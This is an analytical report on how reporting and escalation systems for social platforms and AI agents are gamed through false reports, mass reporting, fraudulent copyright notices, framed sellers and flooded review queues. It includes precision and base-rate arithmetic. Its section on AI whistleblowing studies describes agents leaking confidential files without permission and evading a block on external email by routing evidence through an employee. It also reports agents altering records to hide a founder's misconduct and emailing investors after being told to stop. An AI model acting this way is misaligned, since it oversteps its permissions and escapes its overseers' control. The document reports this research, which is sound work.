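# How reporting and escalation systems for AI can be gamed, and designs that resist it

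## From a report to a penalty: how the pipeline works

Reporting and escalation systems are the procedures an organisation uses to find out that someone may have broken its rules and to decide what to do about it. Social media platforms have long used them. A user reports a post, a moderator reviews it, and the platform may remove the post or its author. Companies that offer AI chatbots now apply similar systems to their users. Researchers have also proposed them for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act with little supervision, for example by trading in a market with other agents. In each setting, an accusation can lead to a penalty, and someone who understands the process can use it against an innocent party or stop it from working.

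The process has five stages. The first is a flag, any signal that puts a target up for review. A flag may be a report (a claim by a person or an AI agent that the target broke a rule) or an automated alarm. Aggregation then combines the flags about one target into a single score or decision, using a rule that can be as simple as reviewing any target with three reports. During verification, a reviewer (a person or a model) examines the evidence. Escalation passes the case to a more careful, costly or powerful stage, such as a senior investigator or the police. The penalty comes last. Real systems skip and reorder these stages. For example, a platform that automatically suspends an account after enough reports does no verification until the target appeals.

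### Where flags come from

People who report the posts they see can know things about them that no platform does. They can recognise their own photograph in a stranger's post, or know that an apparent threat is an old joke between friends. They see much less of what happens to their report. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023), an interview study of 25 social media users who had recently flagged something, found large gaps in their understanding of how platforms judge flags. YouTube only thanked them with a pop-up, while Facebook offered a page where they could check on past flags. The sample is small and deliberately favours people from marginalised groups, but YouTube's design has an obvious drawback for any user, because people who never learn the outcome of their reports cannot learn to report better.

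The reviewer receives very little information from the reporter. On Reddit, a report consists of one choice among 14 categories of violation, according to Shim and Jhaver's *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024). They asked 2,936 Americans to flag inappropriate posts through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. A text box for comments gave people a stronger sense of having a say, and showing the platform's guidelines made the process seem more transparent. The experiment measured how reporters felt about the form, so it doesn't show whether either feature makes reports more accurate. The reviewer also can't tell from the chosen category why someone filed the report. Shim and Jhaver note that people also flag posts to express political disagreement, to get a post taken down in concert with others, or to settle a personal score. They also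 point to bystanders who see a violation and don't flag it.

Monitors are automated systems, often language models, that watch behaviour and raise flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools the company runs over ChatGPT, including classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. Such tools cover far more conversations than staff could read, and they can detect a pattern across a long exchange in which each message looks harmless. But they have no information about the user's life outside the chat, so they may not be able to tell a novelist from a would-be attacker who types the same question. OpenAI concedes that its tools can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance.

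AI agents that report other agents are the newest source, and so far mostly a proposal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes several designs for catching agents that secretly cooperate when they should compete. A peer agent trades in the market like the others and sees the moves of those it deals with. It can flag bids that look statistically improbable for a real competitor, such as when a group of bidders seem to be taking turns winning, and it earns a bounty if an overseer verifies the flag. A shadow agent reads messages, price histories and shared memory without competing, and its reward depends only on detecting suspicious correlations or hidden messages. Adversarial agents deliberately disturb the market to see whether the coordination survives.

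Peer agents see ordinary dealings most closely, but they also have the worst conflict of interest, because a penalty for the target removes a competitor. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that can report one another, counts a report as driven by rivalry only if the reporting agent's transcript ties it to competition. Either the agent talks about rivals, rankings or winning in the same stretch of reasoning as the report, or it has earlier called the target a rival and then reports it for something minor or ambiguous. A pattern of reports that only looks strategic does not count without such words.

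This rule may count an agent as strategic for mentioning the rankings while reporting a real violation, and it misses an agent that targets its rivals without mentioning the rankings. Still, it lets researchers use a written record of the agent's reasoning, which platforms don't have for human reporters.

### One case, from flag to ban

A Canadian case that the Wall Street Journal first reported shows how the stages worked at OpenAI. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed flagged ChatGPT conversations that described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leadership applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided not to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account and told no one. The user opened a second account, which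 OpenAI did not detect until after Canada's national police had released the user's name.

OpenAI's description of its process, published in April 2026, shows where these events fit in the pipeline. After the automated flag, trained staff assess the conversation along with the surrounding messages and any pattern of behaviour over time. That covers verification and part of aggregation, though the company gives no rule for how many signals add up to a case. Staff can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or send the case on for closer human review. A limited subset goes to a deeper investigation that rates the risk by structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria for notifying police are deliberately flexible, so a user need not have named a target, a weapon or a date. The penalty for most violations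 is a ban, which may extend to the user's other accounts, and users can appeal.

In the Canadian case, the flag and the first round of verification worked, but employees and executives disagreed about whether the same conversations met the threshold for escalation. Although nobody had gamed the system, the case matters here because it creates pressure to alert the police sooner and more often. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to keep analysing how it assesses imminent and credible risk and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. A lower threshold and a faster line to the police would both help with the next such case, but they would also make it easier for someone malicious to get officers sent to an innocent person's home.

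OpenAI has since announced a more mechanical route to a penalty, which *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if several chats end for that reason. This is an aggregation rule, in which several automated judgements can lead to a suspension though none is serious enough to do so alone.

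After a referral, the outcome depends on institutions that OpenAI does not control. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) relates press accounts of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months talking with ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies the charge and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not he is guilty, the complaint points to a general weakness. Each later stage judges evidence that an earlier stage selected, so a judge in another country may lack context that the first reviewers had.

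### Over 200 referrals, out of how many?

OpenAI linked to two cases, the Brazilian one and a cyberstalking case in Florida, in a post of 30 October 2026, "Community safety report and new protections for teens". The company wrote that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter of the year and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots.

OpenAI published the figure without the context needed to tell whether 200 referrals is a rise or a fall, or whether the company was cautious or zealous in making them. Rijo notes that it gave no total for any earlier quarter and did not say how many users or conversations were behind the referrals, which countries and agencies received them, what share concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave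 no count of banned or paused accounts, did not define the "warning signs" that trigger its stricter responses, and offered no way to check the number independently.

The Brazilian farmer chosen as the example left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the arrest was around 20 June. If those dates are right, OpenAI made that referral before the third quarter began, and it is not one of the 200.

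OpenAI does publish regular counts for other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, for January to June 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data over the same months. These figures at least have a fixed period and a category, but the number of child safety reports is not the number of offenders. OpenAI explained in an earlier report on child safety that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content. It is unclear whether each police referral concerns a different person.

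OpenAI may disclose more in early 2027, when it plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports, covering the second half of 2026. The company has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to particular measures. The most useful measure would be the share of referrals that turned out to be mistaken. That share cannot be calculated from the number of referrals alone, and a simple example shows that it can be far from what one would guess.

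### Base rate, false positive rate and precision

Suppose a market has 1,000 AI agents, 20 of which break the rules. The base rate, the share of targets that break the rules, is 2%. A monitor watches all the agents and flags 90% of the violators. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent targets it flags, is also 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking agents | 18 | 2 | 20 |
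| Innocent agents | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| All agents | about 38 | about 962 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged targets that really broke the rule. Here it is 18 out of about 38, or roughly 48%. The monitor catches nine violators in ten and wrongly flags only one innocent agent in fifty, yet more than half of the agents it flags are innocent. This is because innocent agents outnumber violators by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces about as many flags as catching most of the violators.

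In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of violators that the monitor flags and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

With the market's numbers this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0196), or about 0.48. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2 of the 1,000 agents broke the rules and the monitor were just as accurate, precision would drop to about 8%. Planned violence is surely far rarer among chatbot users than cheating is in this market, so a company cannot sensibly send automated flags straight to the police.

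Reaching 90% precision in the original market with a better monitor alone would require a tenfold cut in the false positive rate, from 2% to about 0.2%. Verifying flags before imposing penalties can achieve the same precision for penalties. Suppose a reviewer confirms all 18 correct flags and clears nine in ten of the false ones. About 2 innocent agents are then penalized alongside the 18 guilty ones, so 90% of the penalties are correct, even though the precision of the flags hasn't changed. The false positive rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured. In this example, 2% of innocent agents are flagged and about 0.2% are penalized, so users can learn little from a company's error rate unless the company names the stage.

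These figures assume that mistakes are accidental. The monitor's 20 false flags fall on whichever innocent agents happen to look suspicious that day, and the reviewer clears most of them because the evidence is weak. Someone who games the system chooses the target and may supply evidence against it, so the market-wide rate of 2% can't be used to estimate the risk to an agent with a determined enemy.

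### What an attacker can want

The simplest aim is to get an innocent target punished. In the market, the target might be a trading agent whose competitor would gain from its suspension. The accuser does not always need to win in the end, because even if an appeal reverses the suspension after a week, the target has still lost a week of trading.

Another attacker may have no particular target and just want to overload the reviewers. Review capacity is already limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. In the market, reviewers may be able to handle 38 flags in a morning. If an attacker adds 400 worthless ones, the 18 that matter may wait for days or get only a glance when they need an hour.

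An attacker can also prevent true reports from being made. Monitors miss some violations, which come to light only if a witness reports them. A violator who can frighten or bribe the witness, or persuade them that reporting is pointless, keeps the case out of the pipeline. The records then look excellent because there are few complaints and the workload is light.

The remaining aim is to make one person's reports count as if they came from many people. Aggregation rules usually treat ten reports as stronger evidence than one, on the assumption that they come from ten separate observers. Fake identities break that assumption. They often help with the other aims too, since a person with a hundred accounts can use them to bury a rival in reports or flood the queue.

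All four kinds of gaming exploit the pipeline's own response to flags, or to their absence, which makes them different from merely hiding a violation. The Canadian user who opened a second account after a ban was evading OpenAI's detection, as is an agent that words its messages to avoid detection by a monitor. Such evasion lowers the 90% in the market example. It is a serious problem with a large literature of its own, but it would make just as much sense if there were no reports or review queues.

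An agent trying to escape a penalty for a forbidden trade can both hide the trade and game the pipeline. Deleting the record of the trade is hiding. The agent is gaming the pipeline if it threatens the trading partner who could report the trade, or files so many complaints that no reviewer gets to the true one.

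## False accusations and planted evidence

Someone who wants an innocent target punished can falsely accuse it, or can make it look guilty so that honest people report it. Both methods are older than AI agents, so most of the evidence about them comes from social media, copyright claims and online marketplaces.

### What makes an accusation false

A malicious false report comes from someone who knows the target did not break the rule, or does not care whether they did. An honest mistake looks the same in the review queue, but the reporter believes the accusation. For example, a user may mistake a joke between friends for a threat and report it. Clearer guidelines might prevent this.

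Reports that only express disagreement are harder to classify. In July 2021 Facebook removed E47, a Vietnamese group that mobilised its members to report posts they did not like, according to Pearson's article for Reuters. The members may have sincerely detested the posts, but a report has to allege that a post broke a rule, so people who merely dislike it end up making a claim they may not believe. Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines mass reporting by its purpose, as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content "incorrectly taken down", so it does not have to determine what each member believed.

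An attacker who plants evidence fabricates the offence itself. Another Vietnamese network created duplicate accounts of the users it wanted to silence, then used the duplicates to report the real accounts as impersonators, according to Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network*. A reviewer investigating such a report would have found two accounts for the same person and had to work out which was genuine. These attackers filed the reports themselves, but an attacker can also plant the evidence and wait for a passer-by or a monitor to find it. The platform then can't punish the reporter for lying, because the reporter described exactly what they saw.

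### Mass reporting

The easiest system to abuse is one that acts on the number of reports before anyone reads them. On the game company Blizzard's forums, a post disappears once it collects enough reports, and moderators review it afterwards. In Blizzard's *Mass flagging abuse*, a moderator acknowledged that some players exploit this by flagging a post from several of their characters, which the forum treats as separate accounts. Moderators can see who flagged a post and what those people flagged before, and they suspend abusers. Suspensions may deter later attacks, but they come after the post has been hidden.

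TikTok said in 2021 that human moderators review reported posts and that mass reporting makes removal no more likely. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* draws on interviews with people who wrote or used scripts that let one person send a surge of reports. They disagreed about whether the scripts worked on innocent videos. One script writer, who described himself as a 14-year-old from Denmark, said his could only bring down videos that broke the rules. Another said the worst outcome for an innocent account was a block of a few minutes. A third said his had removed innocent videos until TikTok fixed the bug he was exploiting. A user of a different tool thought almost any video would be removed unless it was hugely popular.

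There is good evidence that people try this on TikTok but poor evidence of how often they succeed, and nobody can settle that without TikTok's moderation records. The people quoted had reasons to distort the truth, because some sell these tools and others would rather look like vigilantes than bullies. Two academics the newspaper consulted thought the scripts might work, or might have worked when new, but would need constant updating as TikTok adapted.

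The harm to a target is easier to establish. Allen Polyakov, who makes gaming videos, told the Los Angeles Times that TikTok had removed footage of him playing Fortnite, citing nudity or sexual activity, and that strangers joined his live streams to boast about reporting him. He won most of his appeals, but by then the videos had been down for two or three days, and any trend they were part of had often passed.

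Mass reporting has been a business on Instagram. In *The Insta-mafia*, an investigation for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Nicolas Kayser-Bril followed a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used scripts and multiple accounts to report a single user hundreds of times. One of them said that after Facebook suspended the account, he would write in posing as its owner, pass an identity check that seemed automated, and take the account over. The accounts sold for $20 to $50. Kayser-Bril contacted a Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers because her username had appeared in the group's chat. She lost her account two days after he interviewed her.

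Kayser-Bril also found a group in Pakistan with more political targets. It distributed a browser extension for mass reporting and a list of about 400 people to report in 40 countries. They included Ahmadi Muslims, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates for LGBTQ+ people. A man in Belfast on the list could not find out whether the group had reported him, because Facebook told people nothing about the reports against them. Facebook said that it forbids such abuse and had invested significantly in detecting coordinated or automated reporting.

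In Bolivia, a network linked to the government and the ruling party used fake accounts and mass reporting to suppress opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). The Vietnamese network that impersonated its targets sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against them. Gleicher (2021) reports in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* that this network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts. Checking that each reporter was a real person would therefore have let many of the complaints through.

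A target who loses an account can also lose the ability to respond. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, interviewed creators who had been mass reported and found that the attacks left them with few sources of help and restricted their access to the platform's own support. Victims told Kayser-Bril much the same. A publisher of feminist books in Norway said that Facebook's official procedures had never led to anything, and that only personal contacts at the company had restored her accounts and posts.

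### One false notice can be enough

One person can use copyright law to get a rival's web pages removed from search results. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, a search engine is protected from liability for the infringement if it promptly removes a page after receiving a properly completed notice, and it may lose that protection if it ignores the notice. Google therefore has a strong legal reason to act on notices, but it has limited means to check them because it receives requests covering more than 600 million web addresses a year.

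The best documented case of abuse is a lawsuit that Google (2023) brought against two people in Vietnam who appeared to be connected with T-shirt shops. Google alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, most notably those of other T-shirt sellers, and it suspected them of targeting another half a million. They once entered "this is funny game" as their company name, and at other times claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and the Los Angeles Lakers.

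Google nevertheless removed a significant number of the pages from its search results until it or the sites' owners worked out what was happening. The notices hit one large advertiser hardest, targeting more than 35,000 of its pages from August to December 2022, which included the Christmas shopping season. Google estimated that the advertiser and its sellers lost over $5 million, and that Google itself lost between $2 million and $3 million.

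These figures come from Google, which was seeking damages, but it won the case in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*. Every notice carried a declaration under penalty of perjury, but this did little to deter people who gave false names from another country.

A volume threshold would not have helped here, because Google's system was not counting notices. Its weakness is that it treats a correctly completed form as if the claim in it were true. Google acknowledged in its complaint that a fraudulent notice containing all the required elements will often have the same effect as a genuine one.

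### Framing a seller

On marketplaces, attackers can avoid making any claim themselves. Zac Plansky, who sold weapons accessories on Amazon, noticed suspicious five-star reviews of one of his rifle scopes and reported them as fake, according to Newser's summary of a Verge story by Josh Dzieza. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews. Longreads describes the story's wider subject as sellers who sabotage the listings ranked above their own.

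The reviews in such a case are fake and the seller stands to gain from them, so an honest monitor has good reason to flag the product. The deception is only about who wrote them. The trap exploits the usually reasonable assumption that whoever benefits from a violation committed it. Plansky's own report did not clear him, perhaps because a guilty seller who feared detection could file the same report as cover.

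Proving innocence is also difficult, since the seller has to show that they did not write or buy something. According to Longreads, suspended sellers often find that only a confession will get them reinstated. If Amazon counts these confessions as confirmed violations, each successful framing corrupts its records and makes its detection system look more accurate.

Sellers still complain of such sabotage. PPC Land described a 2026 forum post in which an Amazon seller blamed a competitor for a two-week campaign that began with a handful of buyer accounts. No one has verified the seller's claim, and a seller who had broken the rules would have reason to make the same one.

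### When most reports are honest

The best evidence that reporting systems are not full of lies comes from Yahoo Answers, a site where people posted questions for others to answer. Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, studied 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013, along with the 1.5 million users involved. Yahoo neither limited how many reports a person could file nor penalised false ones. Even so, the number of reports each user filed correlated strongly with the number that human inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for reports about questions and 0.92 for reports about answers, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

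Kayes and colleagues conclude that users were generally not exploiting the system, and the numbers make it unlikely that many prolific reporters filed mostly invalid reports. But the correlation doesn't show what share of reports was valid, since it would have been a perfect 1 even if inspectors had upheld exactly three in every ten reports from each user. A false report on Yahoo Answers also gained its author very little compared with what a seller gains by getting a competing shop removed before Christmas.

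Reports were a much weaker guide to which users deserved suspension. Yahoo suspended only a little over half of the 1% of users with the most flags, and about 40% of the users it suspended had never received a flag. Part of the reason is that people who post more collect more flags. Kayes and colleagues corrected for this with a deviance score, which is the number of valid flags a user received minus the number that a straight-line fit predicts for someone who posts that much. Yahoo had suspended about 64% of the top 1% on this score. Suspension is an imperfect measure of guilt, since a user may break minor rules and keep the account, but the comparison shows that a raw count of flags partly measures how active someone is.

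A reporting system can be vulnerable to a targeted attack even when most reports are honest. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 reports in a month, and 98,000 of them are correct, nearly all on posts that get only one or two reports. The other 2,000 come from a group that picks 100 innocent people and sends 20 false reports against one post by each. The platform automatically hides any post with 15 reports. If 50 posts that do break the rules also reach 15, the platform hides 150 posts, and two-thirds of those penalties are wrong even though 98% of all reports were correct.

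Honest reporters spread their reports over whatever they come across, while attackers concentrate theirs, so coordinated groups reach a report threshold more easily. Raising the threshold to 25 would stop a group of 20 accounts only until it found five more, and would leave more real violations up in the meantime.

Google's case has the same structure. Even if all of the roughly 617,000 suspect addresses were targets of fraud, they would be only about 0.1% of the addresses named in the requests Google receives in a year. An audit of a random sample of copyright notices would probably have found nothing wrong, even though false notices cost one retailer millions of dollars.

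### "Many people reported it, so it is probably true"

This argument is sound under the right conditions, and a little probability theory makes the conditions explicit. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a report, meaning how many times more likely a person is to report a guilty target than an innocent one. If n people report independently, then

odds of guilt after the reports = odds before × Lⁿ.

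In the market of 1,000 trading agents, 20 of which break the rules, the odds that a given agent is guilty start at 1 to 49. If L is 5, three independent reports raise the odds to 125 to 49, a probability of about 72%, and five reports raise the probability to 98%. Agreement among witnesses is strong evidence only if the witnesses meet several conditions.

Reporters must have observed the conduct they report. Someone who reports a name from a list, without looking at what the person posted, is just as likely to report the innocent as the guilty. Such reports have a likelihood ratio (L) of 1, so even a thousand of them don't change the odds of guilt. The reports against Polyakov's Fortnite videos are a plausible example, because it is hard to see how anyone who had watched the videos could have reported nudity.

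The reporters must also have judged independently. If five reports all repeat one person's opinion, the reviewer should multiply the odds by 5 only once, which gives a probability of about 9%, instead of five times, which gives 98%. Fake accounts can make one opinion look like five, but the members of E47 could all have been real people and still have been acting on the group's choice of target.

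The condition that reporters have no stake in the outcome is harder to apply. A T-shirt seller who profits when a rival disappears from Google will report the rival whether or not the rival broke the rules, which pushes L towards 1. But victims also have a stake, as do honest traders who lose business to a cheat, and they may be the only people who noticed. Ignoring everyone with a stake would exclude many of the best witnesses, so a stake is a reason to ask for supporting evidence before acting.

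L can even fall below 1. The Vietnamese network chose its targets because they criticised the government, and critics may be no more likely than other users to break Facebook's rules. A sudden surge of complaints against an activist may therefore be better evidence of a campaign than of a violation. Twenty reports are alarming if 50 people saw the post, but could just reflect the usual rate of mistakes if five million did.

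When evidence is planted, agreement among witnesses doesn't show who is guilty, even if the witnesses are honest and independent. Suppose five shoppers who don't know each other separately report fake reviews on a product, and none of them gains from reporting. They agree because they all saw the same fake reviews. Their reports are good evidence that the reviews are fake, but almost no evidence of who wrote them. The calculation treats the reports as five separate pieces of evidence about the seller, so a reviewer who relies on it will be 98% sure that an innocent seller is guilty.

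### AI agents that report without being asked

An AI agent with access to a company's files can end up in the shoppers' position. Several groups have tested whether agents that come across apparent wrongdoing report it unprompted. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of test scenarios called WhistleBench. According to *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), WhistleBench counts a whistleblowing attempt when an agent, without the user's approval, emails an official, a media contact or an internal authority, or saves incriminating correspondence where it has no permission to. The definition covers what the agent does with the information, so passing on a forgery would also count.

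Anthropic ran a similar experiment with Petri, an auditing tool it released in October 2025. In Petri, one model plays the users and simulates the tools, the model under test works through the scenario, and a third model scores the transcript. The researchers placed each model in a fictional organisation, gave it a routine task such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They then removed one feature of the scenario at a time to see which mattered.

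The instructions about independence had the largest effect on whistleblowing scores. When they gave models broad freedom to act, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average score of the seven models compared, about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25. Without that freedom, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. A judge model assigned these scores, so 0.8 does not mean that the model reported in 80% of runs. Models were also less inclined to report when the organisation's leaders were not complicit.

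Some models tried to report an organisation even when the scenario made clear that it was doing no harm. In one version it was releasing clean water into the sea, and in another it was sweetening candy with sugar. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story about corporate wrongdoing more than weighing the harm. If so, someone who wanted to frame a company might need only documents that read like the discovery of a scandal.

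Newer models rarely leaked confidential information to outsiders in one staged scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result, and ran each model 20 times. They counted only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in three runs, six models did it once each, and six never did, for a total of 9 out of 260 runs. This result doesn't show a decline from Anthropic's earlier scores, because the scenarios differ and the new count excludes complaints made inside the company.

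It also leaves out indirect leaks. In an earlier run, the company's systems blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outside auditors. Claude then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a post for researchers at other companies so that it would sound like an ordinary question about methods. Her readers could not have known that an AI agent had supplied the files. If someone had forged them, the accusation would have reached those readers under the name of a sincere human colleague.

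In a second scenario, a founder hid from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered or created records that could hide the evidence. But in another run, after the founder had told it to stop, it wrote to investors from his laptop and warned them not to rely on his figures. Lynch and colleagues regard this warning as a failure, even though it was well meant, because the agent cannot take it back and might be wrong about the founder's guilt. They note that OpenAI's rules forbid its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality, and that Anthropic's rules favour raising concerns or declining to continue.

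A user's instructions can make AI systems report far more often. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems that looked up facts on a simulated message board. Some records contained a message to another AI, such as an instruction to cancel a booking and conceal the change. When the messages were in plain text and nobody had asked about them, the systems told their user in 36 of 128 sessions with a harmful message and 3 of 128 with a harmless one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 29 of the 36 sessions in which a harmful message was reported.

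The researchers then added one sentence asking the assistants to report messages addressed to other AI agents. On a stricter count, which included only reports that identified another AI as the recipient, reports of harmful messages rose from 16 to 127 out of 128, and reports of harmless ones from 2 to 116. The assistants were following instructions, so the harmless cases are not errors. But the messages carried the name of an AI account that had not written them, so an overseer who believed such a report might investigate an agent that someone had framed.

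### What forged documents might do

The researchers did not design any of these experiments to test forgery, but they invented all the incriminating files, and some agents acted on them. An agent with similar freedom would therefore probably sometimes report an innocent company or person if an attacker placed a convincing forgery where the agent would read it. Unlike an agent that accuses a competitor for its own gain, this agent would not be lying, so a penalty for dishonest reporters would miss the attacker.

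How often this would happen is much less certain. The researchers controlled everything the models could see, so there was no authentic bank statement or email to contradict the story. A real company would often have such evidence, and a careful agent might find it. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, which is why Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. But an attacker may be able to try more than once. If the rate of 9 in 260 carried over to forgeries and each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one leak.

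Researchers could directly test how agents handle forged accusations by placing the same one in two sets of files, only one of which also contains genuine records that contradict it. They could then measure whether agents look for contradictory records, and whether finding them stops the agents from reporting.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose a procedure for AI whistleblowing in which a report is protected only if it is coherent and no highly reliable evidence contradicts it. Except in urgent cases, the report must go to internal compliance staff before an outside auditor or a regulator. These rules would catch clumsy forgeries and keep many mistaken reports inside the organisation. A forgery consistent with the other evidence on file would still pass unless reviewers could consult records that the forger had no way to alter.

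## More flags than reviewers can check

When flags arrive faster than reviewers can check them carefully, some cases wait or go unread, and others get only a hurried look. Computer security teams are familiar with this problem, because their software raises alerts around the clock and analysts have to work out which ones matter. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such teams, defines "alert fatigue" using three measurements: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the false positive rate, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. A team has alert fatigue when any of these exceeds what the team can tolerate.

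Reviewers can be overloaded for three reasons. Violations may be so rare that even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent targets. Reporters may send in anything doubtful because they fear punishment for staying silent. Or an attacker may flood the queue with junk. Only the third is an attack, but the first two leave reviewers less spare capacity to handle one.

### Violations are rare

In the example market, where 20 of 1,000 AI agents break the rules, only 18 of the monitor's roughly 38 flags are correct. When violations are this rare, even a low error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Computer security researcher Stefan Axelsson made this argument more than twenty years ago about intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins on a computer network. Ndichu and colleagues still count the rarity of real attacks among the main causes of alert fatigue.

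The formula for precision shows how small the false positive rate has to be. Half of all flags are correct when the monitor flags as many innocent targets as guilty ones, which happens when

f = d × b / (1 − b),

where, as before, f is the false positive rate, d the share of violators flagged and b the base rate. In the market this gives about 1.8%, just under the monitor's actual 2%. If only one event in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor catches 90% of attacks, f has to be about 0.009%, or one harmless event in 11,000. Catching the other 10% of attacks would hardly change that figure, so almost all of the improvement has to come from making fewer mistakes about innocent events.

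Real figures can be worse than this. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large security operation where only about 0.01% of a day's alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst there who checked 100 random alerts a day would find a real attack about once every 100 working days. Other operations may be less extreme, but low rates like this help explain why analysts cut corners. According to the survey, they suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity, and rely too much on the severity scores that their tools assign. These habits leave blind spots that a sophisticated attacker can exploit.

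### Fewer flags for the same catch

When violations are rare, the direct remedy for too many false flags is a monitor that makes fewer mistakes. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced OpenAI's November 2026 release of an image classifier that detects possible child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The article adds that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which is consistent with finding the same number of abusive images among about half as many flags.

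An improvement of that size would cut the market's 38 flags to about 20, of which 18 would be correct. Reviewers would have about half as many flags to read, without losing any correct ones.

A particular company's precision is harder to predict. Newsroom America reports that at fal, an AI media company that tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video tools, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since the first covers only high-confidence flags, which are the easiest to get right, and the second counts bans, which a company may have reasons not to impose even when it removes a user's image. The two services probably also have different base rates, which alone would make their precision differ.

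OpenAI published the classifier's model card, a document that describes how a model was trained and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome this as a rare step in a field where developers have kept performance figures private. Organisations need these figures to decide where to set the threshold for a flag and when to bring in a human reviewer. The card also showed a serious disparity in the classifier's main signal, which flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported.

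If real images resemble the test set, the classifier is more likely to miss the abuse of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers publish no model cards. Judging a monitor only by reviewers' workload and the number of abusive images it finds can hide this kind of disparity, because two tools can find the same number and still differ in which children they miss.

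### Reporters who are afraid to stay silent

Banks must report transactions that might be money laundering to the authorities. American regulators have fined some banks tens of millions of dollars for failing to do so, but nobody fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses an economic model to show how these incentives affect reporting.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is either legitimate or money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and if it does, it gets an imperfect signal, either "suspicious" or "normal". It then decides whether to file a report, which takes staff time. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If investigators uncover laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine.

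Even a transaction that looks normal has some chance of being laundering. The bank will therefore report it whenever

chance of laundering × chance that investigators uncover it × fine > cost of filing.

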